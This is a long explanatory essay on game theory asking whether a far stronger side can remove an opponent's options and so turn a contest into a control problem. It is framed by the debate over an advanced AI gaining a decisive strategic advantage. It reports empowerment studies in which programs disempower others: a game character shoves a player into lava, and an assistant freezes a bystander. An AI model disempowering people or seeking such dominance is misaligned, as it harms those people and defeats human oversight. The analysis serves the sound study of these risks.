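# Removing an opponent's options: can a superior agent turn a contest into a control problem?

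## What separates a game from a control problem?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. John von Neumann laid its foundations in 1928, starting with two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In a control problem, as the term is used here, one agent chooses and nothing in the world chooses against it, though the world may still be random. Steering a ship through rough seas and heating a building in winter are examples, because neither the sea nor the weather makes decisions.

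Strategists have long hoped that a strong enough side could turn a game into a control problem. It would take away the opponent's ability to do anything that matters, and so would no longer need to guess what the opponent will do. Generals have sought this through surprise attacks that destroy an enemy's weapons. In the debate about advanced AI, the same hope or fear appears in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let one actor achieve complete world domination. Judging the idea requires knowing how an opponent's freedom to choose limits the stronger side, which a children's game with two coins can show.

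### Matching pennies

Two players, Even and Odd, each hold a penny and secretly turn it to heads or tails. They show the coins at the same time. If the faces match, Even keeps both pennies, and if they differ, Odd does.

Suppose Odd is much cleverer than Even, remembers every round, and has noticed that Even likes heads. If Even plays heads 60 percent of the time, Odd can win 60 percent of the rounds by always playing tails. Even can prevent this without any cleverness by flipping the penny in private and playing whatever comes up. If Odd then plays heads with probability q, both coins show heads with probability ½q and both show tails with probability ½(1 − q), so they match with probability ½, whatever q is. Odd therefore wins half the rounds on average, however clever or well informed about Even's past play.

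Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, which means choosing among options at random with set probabilities so that the opponent cannot know the choice in advance. The coin must be private as well as fair, because an opponent who sees it, or can work out how it will land, wins every time. The computer scientist Dusko Pavlovic uses the game to define randomness, calling a sequence of heads and tails random if no opponent can beat it when it is used as a strategy for matching pennies.

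Flipping a coin keeps Even safe, but it also means Even can't exploit Odd's bad habits and wins exactly half the time. Odd's edge against a private fair coin is zero. This is the plainest case of a bounded edge, an advantage that the structure of the game limits so that more skill cannot enlarge it.

### Von Neumann's theorem

Most contests favour one side, including the one that opens the zero-sum chapter of Anna Karlin and Yuval Peres's textbook, *Game Theory, Alive*. Hider has two gold coins. He puts either one in his left hand or both in his right, and Chooser names a hand and keeps any coins in it. If Chooser always picks the same hand, she can't guarantee herself any coins, because Hider can use the other. Hider can limit his loss to one coin by always using his left hand. Without randomness, the theory doesn't determine a result between these two limits.

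The gap closes when both players choose at random. If Chooser names the left hand two times in three, she wins ⅔ of a coin on average wherever Hider hides, since she gets ⅔ × 1 when the single coin is in the left hand and ⅓ × 2 when the pair is in the right. Hider can also use the left hand two times in three, and then he loses ⅔ of a coin on average whichever hand she names. The game favors Chooser, but understanding Hider's character won't win her more than ⅔ of a coin on average if he plays this way.

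Von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a number like this, the value of the game. Write the payoffs in a table A, with a row for each action of the first player and a column for each action of the second. If x is the first player's mixed strategy and y the second's, then xᵀAy is the first player's average gain, and the minimax theorem states that

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{T}Ay \;=\; V \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{T}Ay$$

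The first player chooses the mix of moves with the best worst-case average payoff, and so gets at least the game's value, V, on average, even against an opponent who knows the mix. The second player does the same and loses at most V on average. Both players can reveal their probabilities, as long as neither sees which move the other has drawn before choosing their own.

One half of the equation is easy, since the amount one player can guarantee winning cannot exceed the limit the other can guarantee on his losses. Karlin and Peres prove the other half with geometry. If the second player has no mix that holds the first player's gain to some number λ, then each of his mixes gives a list of gains, one for each row of the table, with at least one entry above λ. They subtract λ from every entry and collect all such lists, together with every list that is at least as large in each place. The collection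 is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and leaves out the list of all zeros, so a flat plane separates it from zero. The direction at right angles to that plane has no negative components. Rescaled so that its components add up to one, it becomes a single mixed strategy that earns more than λ against everything the second player can do.

So if the first player has a counter worth at least V to each of the opponent's mixed strategies, she also has one strategy worth at least V against all of them. Having a counter to each single move is a much weaker condition. Odd has a perfect counter to heads and another to tails, but no plan that beats both.

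### Uncertainty with nobody behind it

A problem can involve uncertainty even without an opponent. In an exercise by Karlin and Peres, a vendor named Bob can stock his stand for rain, with umbrellas, or for sunshine, mostly with sunglasses, and he loses whatever he doesn't sell. If he stocks for rain, he makes 2,500 dollars in rain and loses 1,500 in sunshine. If he stocks for sunshine, he makes 3,500 dollars in sunshine and loses 1,500 in rain. If it rains on half of all days, stocking for sunshine earns 1,000 dollars a day on average, and stocking for rain earns 500. Bob should therefore stock for sunshine every day, and it does him no harm if everyone knows his plan, because the weather doesn't depend on it.

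If a malicious player controlled the weather, that player would see Bob stocking sunglasses and send rain every day, costing him 1,500 dollars each time. Bob would have to randomize, as Even does. His best strategy would be to stock for rain with probability 5/9 each day, which guarantees him an average of about 722 dollars a day. Real weather is just as uncertain, but it doesn't depend on what Bob stocks.

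Extra information can also hurt a player in a game, but not in a control problem. A better forecast can never hurt Bob, because he can ignore it and nobody watches what he does with it. Karlin and Peres describe a game in which a fair coin selects one of two payoff tables. Only the first player learns which, but she has to move first. She averages 3 if she takes the better row each time, because her move tells her opponent how the coin fell, and 5 if she plays as though she knew nothing. The Allies had a similar problem in the Second World War after Polish and British cryptanalysts broke the German Enigma cipher, because acting on a decoded message could show the Germans that their code was no longer safe.

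Some uncertainty would remain even without an opponent. Heninger, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), argued this from chaos theory, the study of systems in which small errors grow exponentially with time. After a finite time, most of an observer's initial measurements become useless for prediction. Heninger estimated that large atmospheric simulations are useful for about ten days, after which they do worse than historical climate records for the same place. Better instruments can extend such a limit a little, but no intelligence can remove it, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits measurement at the atomic scale and chaos can amplify that tiny uncertainty until it affects things people can see. Often the statistics stay predictable when individual events do not, as with climate and weather, though in some chaotic systems the statistics also drift unpredictably.

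Heninger concluded that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence. Commenters on the post objected that prediction is only one way of coping with chaos. People deal with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by preparing for whatever comes, one wrote, and an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the player can still act on it. This is a good objection about control, but it doesn't refute Heninger's point about prediction.

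In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener explained how feedback lets a machine cope with conditions nobody has forecast. The machine adjusts itself according to what it has actually done, whereas a clockwork figure only carries out what its maker set in advance. Wiener's example is a heavy gun, which swings easily on a warm day, when its grease is soft, and lags behind its orders on a cold day. A device that measures the lag and adds a push in proportion makes the gun perform nearly the same on both days. The correction needs limits, because too strong a push sends the gun past its mark and into wider and wider swings. Similarly, a driver who corrects each swerve as it happens can handle a light car or a heavy truck without separate habits for each.

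But the gun also has a target. A pilot who sees where the shells are going will turn, whereas grease does not stiffen in response when the gunner compensates for it. Wiener described this difference in theological terms. *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes him asking whether the devil that a scientist fights is Manichaean, "a contrary force opposed to order", or Augustinian, "the very absence of order itself". Friction and storms are Augustinian, and the pilot is Manichaean.

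Another of Heninger's readers argued that someone who knows a chaotic system very precisely can in principle steer it with tiny nudges, but that other agents in the system can watch for the effects and cancel them with far less intelligence than the nudging took. They can also base their own decisions on randomness that the steering agent cannot influence. The reader added that this holds "unless your impact can reliably disable them".

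### A test for control

A side has control when it has a plan that reaches its goal however the opponent replies. The plan may include watching and correcting, as Wiener's gun does. If reaching the goal scores 1 and failure scores 0, the value of the game is the best chance of success that a side can guarantee, and control means that this chance is 1. Where dice or weather also affect the outcome, requiring certainty is too strict, so a side has control if the opponent's most hostile reply leaves it no worse off than the most helpful one would.

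Submarine Salvo, another example from Karlin and Peres, shows what it takes to pass. A submarine lies across two adjacent squares of a three-by-three grid, and a bomber that cannot see it drops one bomb on one square. The submarine has twelve possible positions. Its captain's best strategy is to choose at random among the eight that include a corner, and the bomber's is to choose at random among the four squares in the middle of a side. The bomber then hits one time in four, and even a pilot who is very good at predicting submarine captains can do no better against a captain who plays this way.

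There are three ways to raise that to certainty:

- **Remove the replies.** Suppose nets pen the submarine into the top row. The captain still has a choice, since the boat can lie to the left or to the right. Both positions cover the top middle square, and one bomb there always hits. The nets did not have to take away every option, only enough of them that one bomb could deal with whatever remained.
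- **Make the replies irrelevant.** Leave the captain all twelve positions and give the bomber four bombs, one for the middle square of each side. Any two adjacent squares include exactly one of those four, so the boat is hit wherever it lies. With two bombs the best guaranteed chance is a half and with three it is three quarters. Up to that point extra strength helps, but the captain's choice still counts.
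- **Make the replies unattractive.** The captain keeps every hiding place and the bomber keeps its single bomb, but a threat against the captain's home port persuades him to surface.

Nets and extra bombs work whatever the captain wants. The threat is a form of coercion, so it works only if he cares about the port and believes the threat. Nothing physical stops him from staying submerged. Strictly, a threat passes the test only when it covers the replies an opponent is willing to make, and identifying those replies again requires working out what he wants and believes.

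### Clausewitz on the undefeated enemy

The classic statement of the problem is much older than game theory. *On War*, which the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz left unfinished when he died in 1831, opens the first chapter of Book One with two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other so that he can resist no further. Clausewitz writes that war is always a collision of two living forces, never the action of a living force on a lifeless mass, because a side that offered no resistance at all would not be at war.

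From this Clausewitz concludes that as long as I have not overthrown my opponent, I have to fear that he will overthrow me. In Michael Howard and Peter Paret's translation he continues, "I am not in control", for the enemy "dictates to me as much as I dictate to him". In Colonel J. J. Graham's older translation, first published in 1874, the undefeated enemy may defeat me, and then I shall be "no longer my own master". In Graham's wording I lose control after a defeat, while in Howard and Paret's I lack it for as long as the enemy can still fight. Their version suits the argument better, because Clausewitz is explaining why both sides keep raising their efforts during a war, and a commander who would lose control only by losing the war would have less reason to raise his.

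Clausewitz's remedy is to disarm the enemy. An enemy gives in only when his situation is worse than the sacrifice his opponent demands, and it must not look temporary, or he will wait for it to improve. The worst situation is to be defenceless, so one must either make him defenceless or put him in a position where he probably will be. A defenceless enemy has no replies left, but one who only sees the danger coming still has to decide to yield, like the submarine captain who hears the threat. The enemy can follow the same reasoning, so each side tries to disarm the other.

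Real wars seldom go that far, and Clausewitz explains why a few pages later. War would reach its logical extreme only if it broke out suddenly with no history behind it, if a single blow decided it, and if the result were final. None of these conditions holds. States know something of each other beforehand and judge one another by what they see. They cannot use all their strength at once, because fortresses, rivers, a whole population and allies who have not yet joined cannot all be brought into one battle, and what they hold back often restores the balance after a first defeat. The conquered state also often regards its defeat as a temporary misfortune that later politics may repair. If the victor's goal is a lasting one, an enemy who can rearm in ten years can still respond.

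## How much is it worth to take away an opponent's option?

A stronger side can usually remove some of an opponent's replies, but seldom all of them. Each removal takes resources, so the stronger side needs to know how much it would gain. In a zero-sum game, the gain is the value of the game after the removal minus the value before it.

### The deletion proof

Take a payoff table A with a column for each of the opponent's actions. Let Y be the set of his mixed strategies, and let Y′ be the smaller set he has left after losing a column. Then for any mixed strategy x that the first player might choose,

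$$\min_{y \in Y'} x^{T}Ay \;\ge\; \min_{y \in Y} x^{T}Ay$$

Removing an opponent's option never lowers the first player's value. Every reply in Y′ was already in Y, so for any x, the worst reply in Y′ is no worse for her than the worst reply in Y. She can therefore keep playing the x that was best before the removal and get at least what she got before. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) states this result and also that gaining an option of her own never lowers her value.

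The proof doesn't show how much she gains, which depends on the game. Consider rock-paper-scissors in which the loser of each round pays the winner 1. When both players can use all three moves, each can choose at random with equal probabilities, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose her opponent can't play scissors. She then has no reason to play rock, because paper does better against both of his remaining moves. If she plays paper with probability p and scissors otherwise, she averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against rock and 1 − p against paper. These are equal at p = 2/3, which guarantees her an average of 1/3 per round. Her opponent can hold her to that by playing paper with probability 2/3 and rock otherwise. If he can't play paper either, he has to play rock, and she can win every round by playing paper.

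The first ban is worth 1/3 and the second 2/3. With only the first ban in place, she still has to hide her choice, because if he knew she always played paper, he would play paper too and tie. She also has to know about the ban and change her play, because choosing all three moves equally often averages 0 against anything he does.

Removing an option gains the first player nothing if the opponent has a best strategy that never uses it, because he can keep playing that strategy and hold the first player to the same value. In Submarine Salvo, netting off the center square would remove only the four positions that the captain never uses, so the bomber would still hit one time in four.

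### A hiding game

Suppose a hider picks one of 100 places and a searcher can look in only one. If both choose at random, she finds him 1 percent of the time, and neither can do better. Her chance rises to 2 percent after she removes 50 places, 10 percent after 90, 50 percent after 98, and 100 percent after 99. The last nine removals account for 90 of the 99 percentage points she gains.

Going from n places to n − 1 raises the searcher's chance by 1/(n(n − 1)), so each removal helps more than the one before. If every removal takes the same effort, a searcher who can do only half the job has little reason to begin, while one who has already removed 90 places has a strong reason to finish. When two places remain, the contest is matching pennies again.

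The finish is steep because the searcher gets only one look. According to *A review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025), Bram introduced a version in 1963 in which she opens boxes one by one until she finds the target and tries to minimize the average time. If each of the n boxes takes a minute to search and she never overlooks the target, the average is (n + 1)/2 minutes.

| Places left | Chance of success with one look | Average minutes if she can keep looking |
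|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 50.5 |
| 50 | 2% | 25.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

Each removal now saves half a minute, whether it comes first or last. Removing only some of the hider's options gives the searcher a steady gain when he has to sit still during the search, but helps her very little when he can act after her first look, as the owner of hidden missiles can.

Places also differ in quality. In *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* (2023), each box has its own search time and its own probability q that one search will find a hider who is there. The hider has an "equalizing" strategy, which makes every box equally attractive to the searcher at the start. In the one-look game the same idea gives the exact value. The hider uses box i with probability proportional to 1/qᵢ, the searcher does the same, and her chance of success is

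$$V = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/q_i}$$

The number of options a searcher removes can be a very poor guide to how much she gains. Suppose a man can hide in any of 99 ordinary boxes, where a look always finds him, or in a dark cellar, where a look finds him one time in a hundred. Her chance of finding him is 1/(99 + 100), or about half of one percent. Sealing the cellar about doubles that chance, while sealing one ordinary box barely changes it. Sealing all 99 ordinary boxes removes 99 of his 100 options but raises her chance to only 1 percent, about the same as sealing the cellar alone.

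### Empowerment

Finding the value of a game requires knowing the payoffs, and a planner may not know the opponent's goals. Artificial intelligence researchers have a measure of an agent's options that doesn't depend on its goals. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) seeks a single quantity that any animal or robot might usefully increase, whatever its task. One of its examples is the board game Othello, in which strategy improved after players discovered "mobility", the number of moves available in a position. Other things being equal, a player with more moves does better.

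Counting moves isn't enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. A reader can turn a page with either hand, but if only the page matters, that is one outcome. Klyubin and colleagues therefore measured how much an agent's actions can affect what it later perceives:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S)$$

A is the action, or a sequence of actions, and S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. The mutual information I(A; S) is the average number of bits of information S provides about A, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions at random. Engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a communication channel. Empowerment is zero when the agent's actions don't affect what it perceives. If the agent can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable outcomes, its empowerment is log₂ N bits.

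A hider with 100 places to hide has 6.6 bits of empowerment. With 50 places he has 5.6 bits, with ten he has 3.3, and with one he has none. If the searcher gets one look and all the places are equally good, her chance of finding him is exactly 2^(−empowerment), so it doubles with every bit he loses. She has to remove 50 places to take away the first bit, which raises her chance from 1% to 2%. When two places are left, removing one takes away the last bit and raises her chance from 50% to 100%.

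This relation fails when options differ in worth, because an opponent can then lose with some empowerment left or be nearly safe with none. The submarine captain has 3.6 bits with all twelve positions and 3 bits without the four in the center, but the bomber's chance of a hit is the same in both cases. If the captain is confined to the top row, he still has one bit, but the bomb always hits. The hider who has only the dark cellar has zero bits, yet the searcher misses him 99 times in 100.

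*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a more extreme case. A person has four possible goals and three turns, and an assistant program decides which controls work. In one arrangement, the person can flip any one of seven switches on each turn or do nothing. That allows 8 × 8 × 8 different histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but none of the switches helps the person reach a goal. In the other arrangement, the person can reach any of the four goals on any of the three turns, or none of them, which allows only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. Someone trying to disarm an opponent by lowering his empowerment would therefore prefer the second arrangement, even though it lets the opponent reach any of his goals.

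*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures a person's power by the goals they could reach. For each possible goal, it takes the probability that the person would reach it if they pursued it, discounted for delay, and raises this number to a power greater than one so that reliable options count for more. It then adds up the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can choose among k goals and be sure of reaching any of them has log₂ k bits. Heitzig and Potham designed the measure for AI systems that should protect human power, but it would work equally well for measuring an opponent's remaining options. It differs from the value of a game because it relies on a model of how the other agents behave, whereas the value assumes that they choose the most damaging reply.

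### Programs that remove options

A program can also be designed to minimize another agent's empowerment. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) built a video-game character that raises its own empowerment and lowers the player's. On a platform surrounded by lava, the character blocked the player's movement. When it was able to push, it shoved the player into the lava and blocked the way back. When it could also heal the player, it did so just enough to keep the player alive but too weak to reach the platform. Keeping the player alive gave the character something to influence, and when the researchers put less weight on the character's own empowerment, it let the player die. The character's model treated all of the player's available actions as equally likely, so it did not account for resistance.

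Programs can also restrain another agent without being designed to. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, simulated two motor-driven pendulums joined at the tips by an elastic cord. Each maximized only its own empowerment, meaning its influence over its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, that pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one down through the cord. When the motors were similar in strength, both pendulums could swing upright together, though each usually had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum.

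Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied an assistant that helps one user on a small grid while a bystander pursues other goals. They counted the bystander as disempowered when the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant would have. This happened in 27 to 96 percent of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and training. When the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps, it disempowered the bystander in 96 percent of layouts if it inferred and pursued the user's goal, and in 27 percent if it maximized the user's empowerment.

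Yang and colleagues suggest that the first assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise interfering with the user's goal, which freezing removed. The second already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing. If that is right, an assistant that plans for another agent's movements has less reason to stop them. However, the bystander followed a fixed path-planning rule and never adapted, so the experiment does not test how well freezing works on someone who tries to avoid it.

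### Removals that hurt the remover

The deletion proof covers only the reply that is worst for the agent, which is what to expect in a zero-sum game. Most real conflicts are not zero-sum, so the opponent may prefer a reply that suits both sides.

Suppose a weaker side can surrender, which is worth 3 to the stronger side and 1 to itself, or fight on, which is worth 0 to both. It surrenders, because 1 is better than 0. If the stronger side removes that option, the weaker side fights on, and the stronger side gets 0 instead of 3. An enemy could do this by accident if it cut a government off from its troops so completely that nobody could order them to stop.

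The proof still holds for the payoff the stronger side can guarantee, which is 0 both before and after the deletion. But the payoff it could expect against an opponent who looks after his own interests has fallen. Leonardos and Melolidakis distinguish these two quantities. A player's worst-case value never rises when the opponent gains options, but her payoff in a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, may rise or fall.

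The two quantities can also give different values to a removal that looks obviously worthwhile. Suppose the weaker side gains another option, a doomsday device that gives both sides a payoff of −10. Surrender is always better for the weaker side than using the device, so the expected result is still surrender and a payoff of 3. But the stronger side's guarantee drops from 0 to −10. As Leonardos and Melolidakis point out, an option that is always worse for the opponent can lower a player's worst-case value without changing her equilibrium payoffs. Destroying the device is worth 10 to a planner who prepares for the worst and nothing to one who is certain that the opponent will act in his own interest.

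Whether the stronger side can safely remove the option to surrender also depends on what its opponent wants. If surrendering were worth −1 to the weaker side, perhaps because it expected a massacre, it would fight on even if it could surrender, so removing the option would not hurt the stronger side. Outside zero-sum games, the stronger side therefore has to know what its opponent wants before it can tell which options to remove, although option removal was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

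### Options nobody listed

The rules of rock-paper-scissors list all three moves, but no rulebook lists everything a government or an army can do. Halpern and Rêgo (2007) point out in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* that standard game theory assumes all the players know all the moves. One of their counterexamples is a war in which one side has a technology that the other is unaware of.

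By the same reasoning as the deletion proof, adding a column to the table can never raise the first player's value, so a table that omits some of the opponent's options can only overstate what she can guarantee. (Omitting some of her own options has the opposite effect.) For example, suppose the searcher has removed 99 of the 100 places on her list and expects to find the hider for certain. If he knows of a place that isn't on the list, he goes there and her chance is zero. It was also zero before she removed any places, so the removals made no difference. If she had known about the extra place, she could have looked there half the time, and her chance would have been one half.

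A player can suspect that such moves exist without knowing what they are. Halpern and Rêgo represent this by adding a "virtual" move to that player's model of the game, with a guess at the payoffs that would follow. They compare this to a chess program, which explores moves to a certain depth and then estimates how good the resulting position is. They suggest that a side may be more willing to make peace if it suspects its enemy has an unknown weapon.

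In the hiding game, suppose the searcher thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the hider has a place she doesn't know about, and that he will use it if he has one. With n places on her list, her chance of finding him is 0.9/n. Removing places can raise this to at most 90 percent. To do better, she has to learn more about him.

The opponent's knowledge is also incomplete. *Active Inference* (2026), a study of how to measure agency in AI systems, distinguishes the control an agent could have in principle, its "objective empowerment", from the control it believes it has. An opponent can deliberately choose only options he has thought of, although he may stumble on others. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) gives the example of a fighter pilot who, in the stress of a dogfight, presses a button he was not considering. Removing an option the opponent has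 never thought of gains nothing at the time, but it prevents him from using that option if he discovers it later. The removal may also give him the idea. Halpern and Rêgo note that investors who use an unfamiliar strategy can make others aware of it. Similarly, a hider who sees the searcher sealing a kind of place he had never considered may start looking for more of them.

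## When does superior strength make the opponent's choices irrelevant?

Removing an opponent's options requires a list of what the opponent can do, and the list may have gaps. A strong enough side can sometimes do without the list and get its result while leaving the opponent every option, as the bomber with four bombs did against the submarine. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs studied this kind of superiority at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute. He set out the theory in *Differential Games* (1965), a book about contests in which both sides move continuously, such as chases.

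### A faster pursuer on open ground

Suppose a pursuer who runs at 10 meters a second is chasing an evader who runs at 8, on an endless flat plane with nothing to hide behind. They start 1,000 meters apart, and the pursuer always runs straight at the point where the evader is now. That closes the gap by 10 meters every second, and the evader can reopen it by 8 at most. The gap shrinks by at least 2 meters a second, so the chase can't last longer than

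$$T = \frac{D}{v_P - v_E} = \frac{1000}{10 - 8} = 500 \text{ seconds}$$

The evader can zigzag, double back or choose each turn at random, but the best choice is to run directly away, which makes the chase last the full 500 seconds. An evader who instead runs in a straight line at right angles to the pursuer's first approach lasts 278 seconds. A pursuer who correctly guessed that course could head straight to the interception point and catch the evader in 167 seconds. Guessing saves time against a careless evader, but the pursuer doesn't need to guess to catch the evader, and no guess shortens the 500-second chase if the evader runs directly away.

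*On the Suicidal Pedestrian Differential Game* (Exarchos, Tsiotras and Pachter, 2014) notes that when both sides can turn freely, being faster is both necessary and sufficient for capture. A pursuer who runs at 10 meters a second and starts 1,000 meters behind can take 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, to catch an evader who runs at 9.9, and may never catch one who runs at 10.

The pursuer's guaranteed capture also depends on the plane being endless. If there is a shelter 3,000 meters behind the evader, he reaches it after 375 seconds with the pursuer still 250 meters back. To be sure of catching him first, the pursuer would have to run faster than 10.7 meters a second, whereas any speed above 8 was enough on the endless plane.

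### A pursuer that turns badly

Isaacs's best-known game is the "homicidal chauffeur", in which a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in an endless parking lot. The driver wins by getting within a distance l of the pedestrian, and each can see the other. The car is faster, but its turning radius is at least R, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. If R is large enough, the pedestrian can let the car come close and step aside at the last moment. The car overshoots, and the pedestrian can do the same each time it returns.

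Isaacs found the exact condition, which Bopardikar, Bullo and Hespanha, in *A cooperative Homicidal Chauffeur game*, restate. If γ is the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's, the driver can force a capture from any starting position when

$$\frac{l}{R} > \sqrt{1-\gamma^2} + \gamma \arcsin\gamma - 1$$

Otherwise the pedestrian can escape forever, unless he starts in a bad place, such as two steps in front of the bumper.

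If a car moves at 6 meters a second and a pedestrian at 3, γ is ½ and the right-hand side is 0.866 + 0.262 − 1, or about 0.128. If the driver has to get within 1 meter, he needs a turning radius below 1/0.128, or about 7.8 meters. A car with a turning radius of 6 meters can always catch the pedestrian, but a truck with a radius of 10 meters may never catch him.

Doubling the truck's speed doesn't help it. At 12 meters a second γ falls to ¼, and the truck could catch the pedestrian with a turning radius of up to nearly 32 meters. But with the same grip on the road, the turning radius grows with the square of the speed, so the truck needs 40 meters and the pedestrian still escapes. When the pedestrian is much slower than the vehicle, the right-hand side of the condition is close to γ²/2, so under this grip limit the vehicle's speed cancels out almost completely. To catch the pedestrian, the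 truck needs tires with more grip.

Isaacs called the line between the winning and losing starting positions the barrier. Exarchos and colleagues explain that the game crosses it only when a player makes a mistake. Cleverness therefore helps the driver a lot against a pedestrian who panics, but not against one who starts on the safe side of the barrier and knows the right moves.

The driver needs to know the pedestrian's top speed, though not which way he will run. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues, 2025) studies a pedestrian who hides his top speed by running slowly at first and speeding up when the car reaches a chosen position. When the driver only has to turn toward the pedestrian and then chase him in a straight line, the trick doesn't help, because the pedestrian always lasts longer by running fast from the start. From some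 other positions, the paper's calculations show that the trick delays capture.

Misjudging the pedestrian's top speed can leave the driver unable to force a capture, which is worse than a delay. The car that turns in 6 meters always catches a pedestrian who can run at 3 meters a second, but one who can run at 3.5 is over the threshold and can escape forever. A driver who had only seen the faster pedestrian run at 3 would be wrongly certain that he could force a capture.

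Using more pursuers can make up for a vehicle's poor turning. Bopardikar and colleagues designed a strategy for a group of cars, none of which could catch the pedestrian alone. The cars follow one another in a chain, spaced so closely that he can't slip between two of them without being hit, and the leader curves round until the chain forms a closed loop around him. The strategy is based on how dolphins and killer whales herd prey that can turn more sharply than they can. The pedestrian can still move as he likes inside the loop. The number of cars the method needs rises without limit as his speed approaches theirs.

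### Colonel Blotto

The French mathematician Émile Borel proposed the Colonel Blotto game in 1921. Unlike a chase, which has one target, the game has several battlefields. Each side divides a fixed force among them without seeing how the other has divided its own, and whichever side sends more units to a battlefield wins it.

Suppose Blotto has 100 units, his enemy has 9, and there are ten fields. Blotto can win every field by sending 10 units to each, without knowing the enemy's plan, because the enemy couldn't win a field even by sending all 9 units there. Dziubiński (2025) points out in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* that every plan is then a best reply for the weaker side, since they all lose all ten fields.

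Now give the enemy 50 units. If Blotto still sends 10 to every field, an enemy who expects it can send 12 units to each of four fields and win all four. Blotto does better by randomizing. The economist Brian Roberson solved the game for three or more fields in 2006, assuming that both sides can divide their forces as finely as they like. Roberson and Kvasov (2008), in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, set out the solution, which in this case works as follows:

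- **Blotto** draws a number for each field that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20, and links the draws so that they always add up to 100. Each unit the enemy sends to a field, up to 20, then buys a 1-in-20 chance of winning it. Fifty units buy 50/20, or 2.5 fields on average, however he spreads them.
- **The enemy** leaves each field empty half the time and otherwise also draws a number between 0 and 20, with the total fixed at 50. If Blotto sends x units to a field, he wins it with probability ½ + x/40. Over ten fields that comes to 5 + 100/40, or 7.5 fields on average.

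So the enemy wins a quarter of the fields with half of Blotto's force, and Blotto's edge, though large, is bounded.

The formula changes for weaker enemies, in this example those with fewer than 20 units. The payoffs in that range come from Roberson's *Errata* (2010), a correction to the original paper.

| Enemy's units, against Blotto's 100 | Fields the enemy wins on average, out of ten |
|---|---|
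| 100 | 5 |
| 50 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0 |

When the enemy has fewer than 20 units, each further unit he loses hurts him more than the last, as in the hiding game, though the effect is much weaker. The game with whole units is harder to analyze. Dziubiński solved it for enemies with 10 or fewer units, or with 18 or more, but left the cases from 11 to 17 open.

Because there are ten fields, Blotto is certain to win them all only if he has more than ten times the enemy's force. With twenty fields, 100 units spread evenly would put only 5 on each, and an enemy with 9 units could win almost 0.9 of a field on average. A weaker side can therefore make the outcome uncertain again by opening more fields, without gaining any strength.

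The threshold also depends on what counts as winning. Suppose Blotto again has 100 units against the enemy's 50 on ten fields, and whoever wins more fields wins the contest. If Blotto sends 10 units to each field, he is certain to win, because the enemy would need more than 50 units to beat him on five. But if the enemy needs to win only one field, he can send all 50 units to a field chosen at random. Blotto can have 50 or more units on at most two fields, so the enemy succeeds at least 80% of the time.

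Better information doesn't always make up for having less force. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019) considers fields of unequal value, where only the weaker side knows which ones are valuable. If the number of fields n is even, a stronger side with more than n/2 times the enemy's force can guarantee itself at least half of the total value on average. It does this by sending more than the enemy's entire force to each of the n/2 fields it expects to be worth most. With ten fields, that takes just over five times the enemy's force.

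### Forced wins

In chess, both players see the whole board, and a player may reach a position from which he can force checkmate. His opponent may still have many legal moves, but he has a winning reply to each. For example, a king and rook can force mate against a bare king from almost any position, in at most 16 moves if the side with the rook moves first. The defender's moves can affect where and how soon the mate happens, but can't prevent it.

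In chess, the positions from which White can force a win can in principle be found by working backward from checkmate. The procedure first marks every position in which Black is checkmated. It then marks each position where White is to move and can reach a marked one, and each position where Black is to move and has legal moves, all of which lead to marked ones. This second step is repeated until there is nothing new to mark. Black can avoid losing from any position left unmarked, whatever White does.

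*The Role of Visibility in Pursuit / Evasion Games* (Kehagias, Mitsche and Prałat, 2014) uses the general theorem behind this. The theorem covers games in which two players take turns in full view of each other, one trying to reach a target and the other trying to prevent it. From every position, one of the players can force a win with a "memoryless" strategy, which chooses each move from the current position alone. Remembering the opponent's past moves adds nothing to what the winner can guarantee, whereas in matching pennies a record of Even's habits was the only thing Odd could use.

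The theorem also implies that if Black can hold a chess position, White can't force a win, however well White plays, and can win only if Black makes a mistake. Strong players beat weak ones almost every time because weak players make mistakes.

Kehagias and colleagues apply the theorem to a game in which cops chase a robber through a building, one room at a time. The building's "cop number" is the smallest number of cops that can guarantee a capture. Every building has one, because a cop in each room is always enough. If the rooms form a ring of four or more, a single cop will never catch a robber who keeps moving ahead of him, but two cops closing in from opposite sides will. Adding a cop may not change who can force a win until the total reaches the cop number.

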